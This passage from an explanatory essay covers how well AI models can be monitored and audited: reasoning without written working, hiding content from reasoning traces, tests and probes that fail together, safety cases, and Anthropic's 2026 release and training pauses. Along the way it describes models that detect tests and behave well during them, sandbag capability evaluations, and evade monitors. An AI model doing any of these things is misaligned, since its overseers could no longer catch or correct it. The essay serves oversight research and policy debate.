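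But he thought that perfect honesty was too high a standard. An auditor mainly needs to know whether a model could carry out a harmful plan without revealing it in the text. If the plan is complicated enough, the model may have to write down intermediate steps, just as most people need paper for long multiplication. The more reasoning the model can do without writing it down, the less protection this gives.

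Recent models can do a lot more. AISI has been testing them for monitorability, which it defines as how well people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected when it warned about the problem in May.

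One test measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing out its working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates, and skill at solving maths problems this way may not carry over fully to planning a deception. But if models need to write out their working only for tasks above some level of difficulty, that level has risen a lot.

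AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the result shows that they can control what they write but doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary use.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "Alignment is not solved" and argues that this makes it more important to track what AI agents are doing. It mentions recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing. When a model's writing provides weaker evidence, developers have a good reason to invest in tools that inspect its internals. But those tools also become harder to test, because researchers have less writing to compare with the tools' readings.

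### Checks that fail together

Nanda favours what engineers call the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer of protection has holes and a failure gets through only where the holes line up. How much the extra layers help depends on how often that happens. If m₁ is the share of misaligned models that the first check misses, then

share missed by both = m₁ × share of those that the second check also misses

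Suppose two checks each miss 10% of misaligned models. If the misses are independent, the second check misses 10% of the models that got past the first, so only 1% of misaligned models get past both. But if the second check misses 60% of the models that got past the first, 6% get past both. You can't tell which of these is true from the accuracy of each check alone.

The next table shows what this does to the value of a pass. It assumes that 90% of aligned models pass both checks.

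| Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses | Missed by both | Aligned after passing both, if training works 80% of the time | Aligned after passing both, if training works 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% | 99.7% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 3% | 99.2% | 88.2% |
| 60% | 6% | 98.4% | 78.9% |
| 100% | 10% | 97.3% | 69.2% |

The 60% figure can arise when both checks fail for the same reason. Suppose about 6 of every 100 misaligned models can detect tests and show no suspicious behaviour or activations during them. A behavioural test misses these six, and so does a probe that reads activations during the test. Even if both checks are very good at catching the other 94, together they still miss about 6%. Adding a third check during the same tests wouldn't catch the six either. The developers would need a different kind of evidence, such as monitoring in real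 use or an analysis of how the training data could have produced such a model.

There is some evidence that internal tools catch problems that behavioural tests miss. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, steering uncovered misaligned actions by a model with a perfect test score. The AuditBench results are less encouraging, because internal tools helped most with the models that were already easiest to catch. Researchers could run both kinds of check on the same models with planted flaws and count the flaws that both miss. That would not show how many natural flaws both miss, but it would be better than assuming the two kinds of check fail independently.

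### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers state a main claim, divide it into smaller claims, and give the evidence for each, rather than reporting test results and leaving readers to interpret them. Critics can then challenge a particular step in the argument.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 is an example of this kind of argument. It uses inspection mainly to support the claim that an assessment found no sign of dangerous goals. A search of the model's internals that finds no such goals adds to the evidence from tests and transcripts, provided that the tools could have detected them.

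Inspection could also help support the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals. Anthropic based this claim partly on the model's poor record at completing secret tasks under a monitor, but a model with something to hide might fail on purpose to seem less capable. Evidence from its activations that it was really trying would make the result more convincing. To support the claim that training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, developers could inspect copies of the model saved during training for signs of such goals.

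A safety case can also rely on protection outside the model, such as restricted access and monitors that block harmful actions. Suppose that a model has passed two checks and still has a 1.6% chance of being misaligned, as in the 80% column of the table when both checks miss 6%. If a misaligned model would try to do serious harm and the monitors would fail to stop it 10% of the time, the overall risk is

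1.6% × 10% = 0.16%

But a misaligned model that got past the checks is probably better than average at avoiding detection. If such models evade the monitors half the time, the risk is 0.8%, five times as high. A developer who multiplies success rates from separate experiments will therefore tend to underestimate the risk.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that today's science of risk assessment can settle which models to block. He expects these decisions to remain contested judgement calls. He still wants governments to have the power to make them, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. His group would rather slow AI development by limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research than make progress conditional on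 safety cases.

### What an audit has to establish

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. California already requires such developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Rules like these make it easier to check whether a company does what it has promised. But a company could follow its published procedures and still release a misaligned model if those procedures could not detect the misalignment.

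In 2025 Amodei opposed requiring companies to scan their models' internals, because the practice was so undeveloped that it was unclear what a law should require. He preferred making companies disclose how they tested models before release, including any use of interpretability. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes much stronger rules. Companies would have to assess risks, including misalignment, whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would also have to test the models, and evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees. Lifland supports all three proposals.

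Access of this kind would let auditors check whether the company's monitors work as described and examine training records, which can reveal flaws hidden in the finished model. They would still not know how often problems are missed, and they would have no definition of "aligned" to test against. For now, an auditor can establish that a company looked competently for certain problems and reported its findings honestly, which would be valuable evidence, though more about the search than about the model.

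### What Anthropic's pause shows

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced several separate delays. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect attempts to use a model for harm, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

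The third delay affects a model Anthropic has yet to train. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company has postponed the first stage of training from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

So the evidence missing for a general release was mainly about users, not the model's goals. A model that does exactly what a user intends can still help that user break into a hospital's computers, so even a perfect inspection that found no hidden goals would not have shown that such a model was safe to release. The limit on internal use had more to do with alignment, since it gave Anthropic time to test the model and improve how it caught bad behaviour. There too, the company relied on several kinds of protection rather than waiting for inspection alone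 to show that the model was safe.

Ending the training delay also depends on judgement, since Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. That is a serious commitment of resources, but outsiders can't tell from it what result would satisfy the company. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had recently declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

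Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks from AI very small. He writes that keeping control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Lifland agrees that slowing down helps, but thinks making the risks that small would take many years and probably an international agreement. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI. His group used its model to estimate that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the actual delay will be slightly longer.
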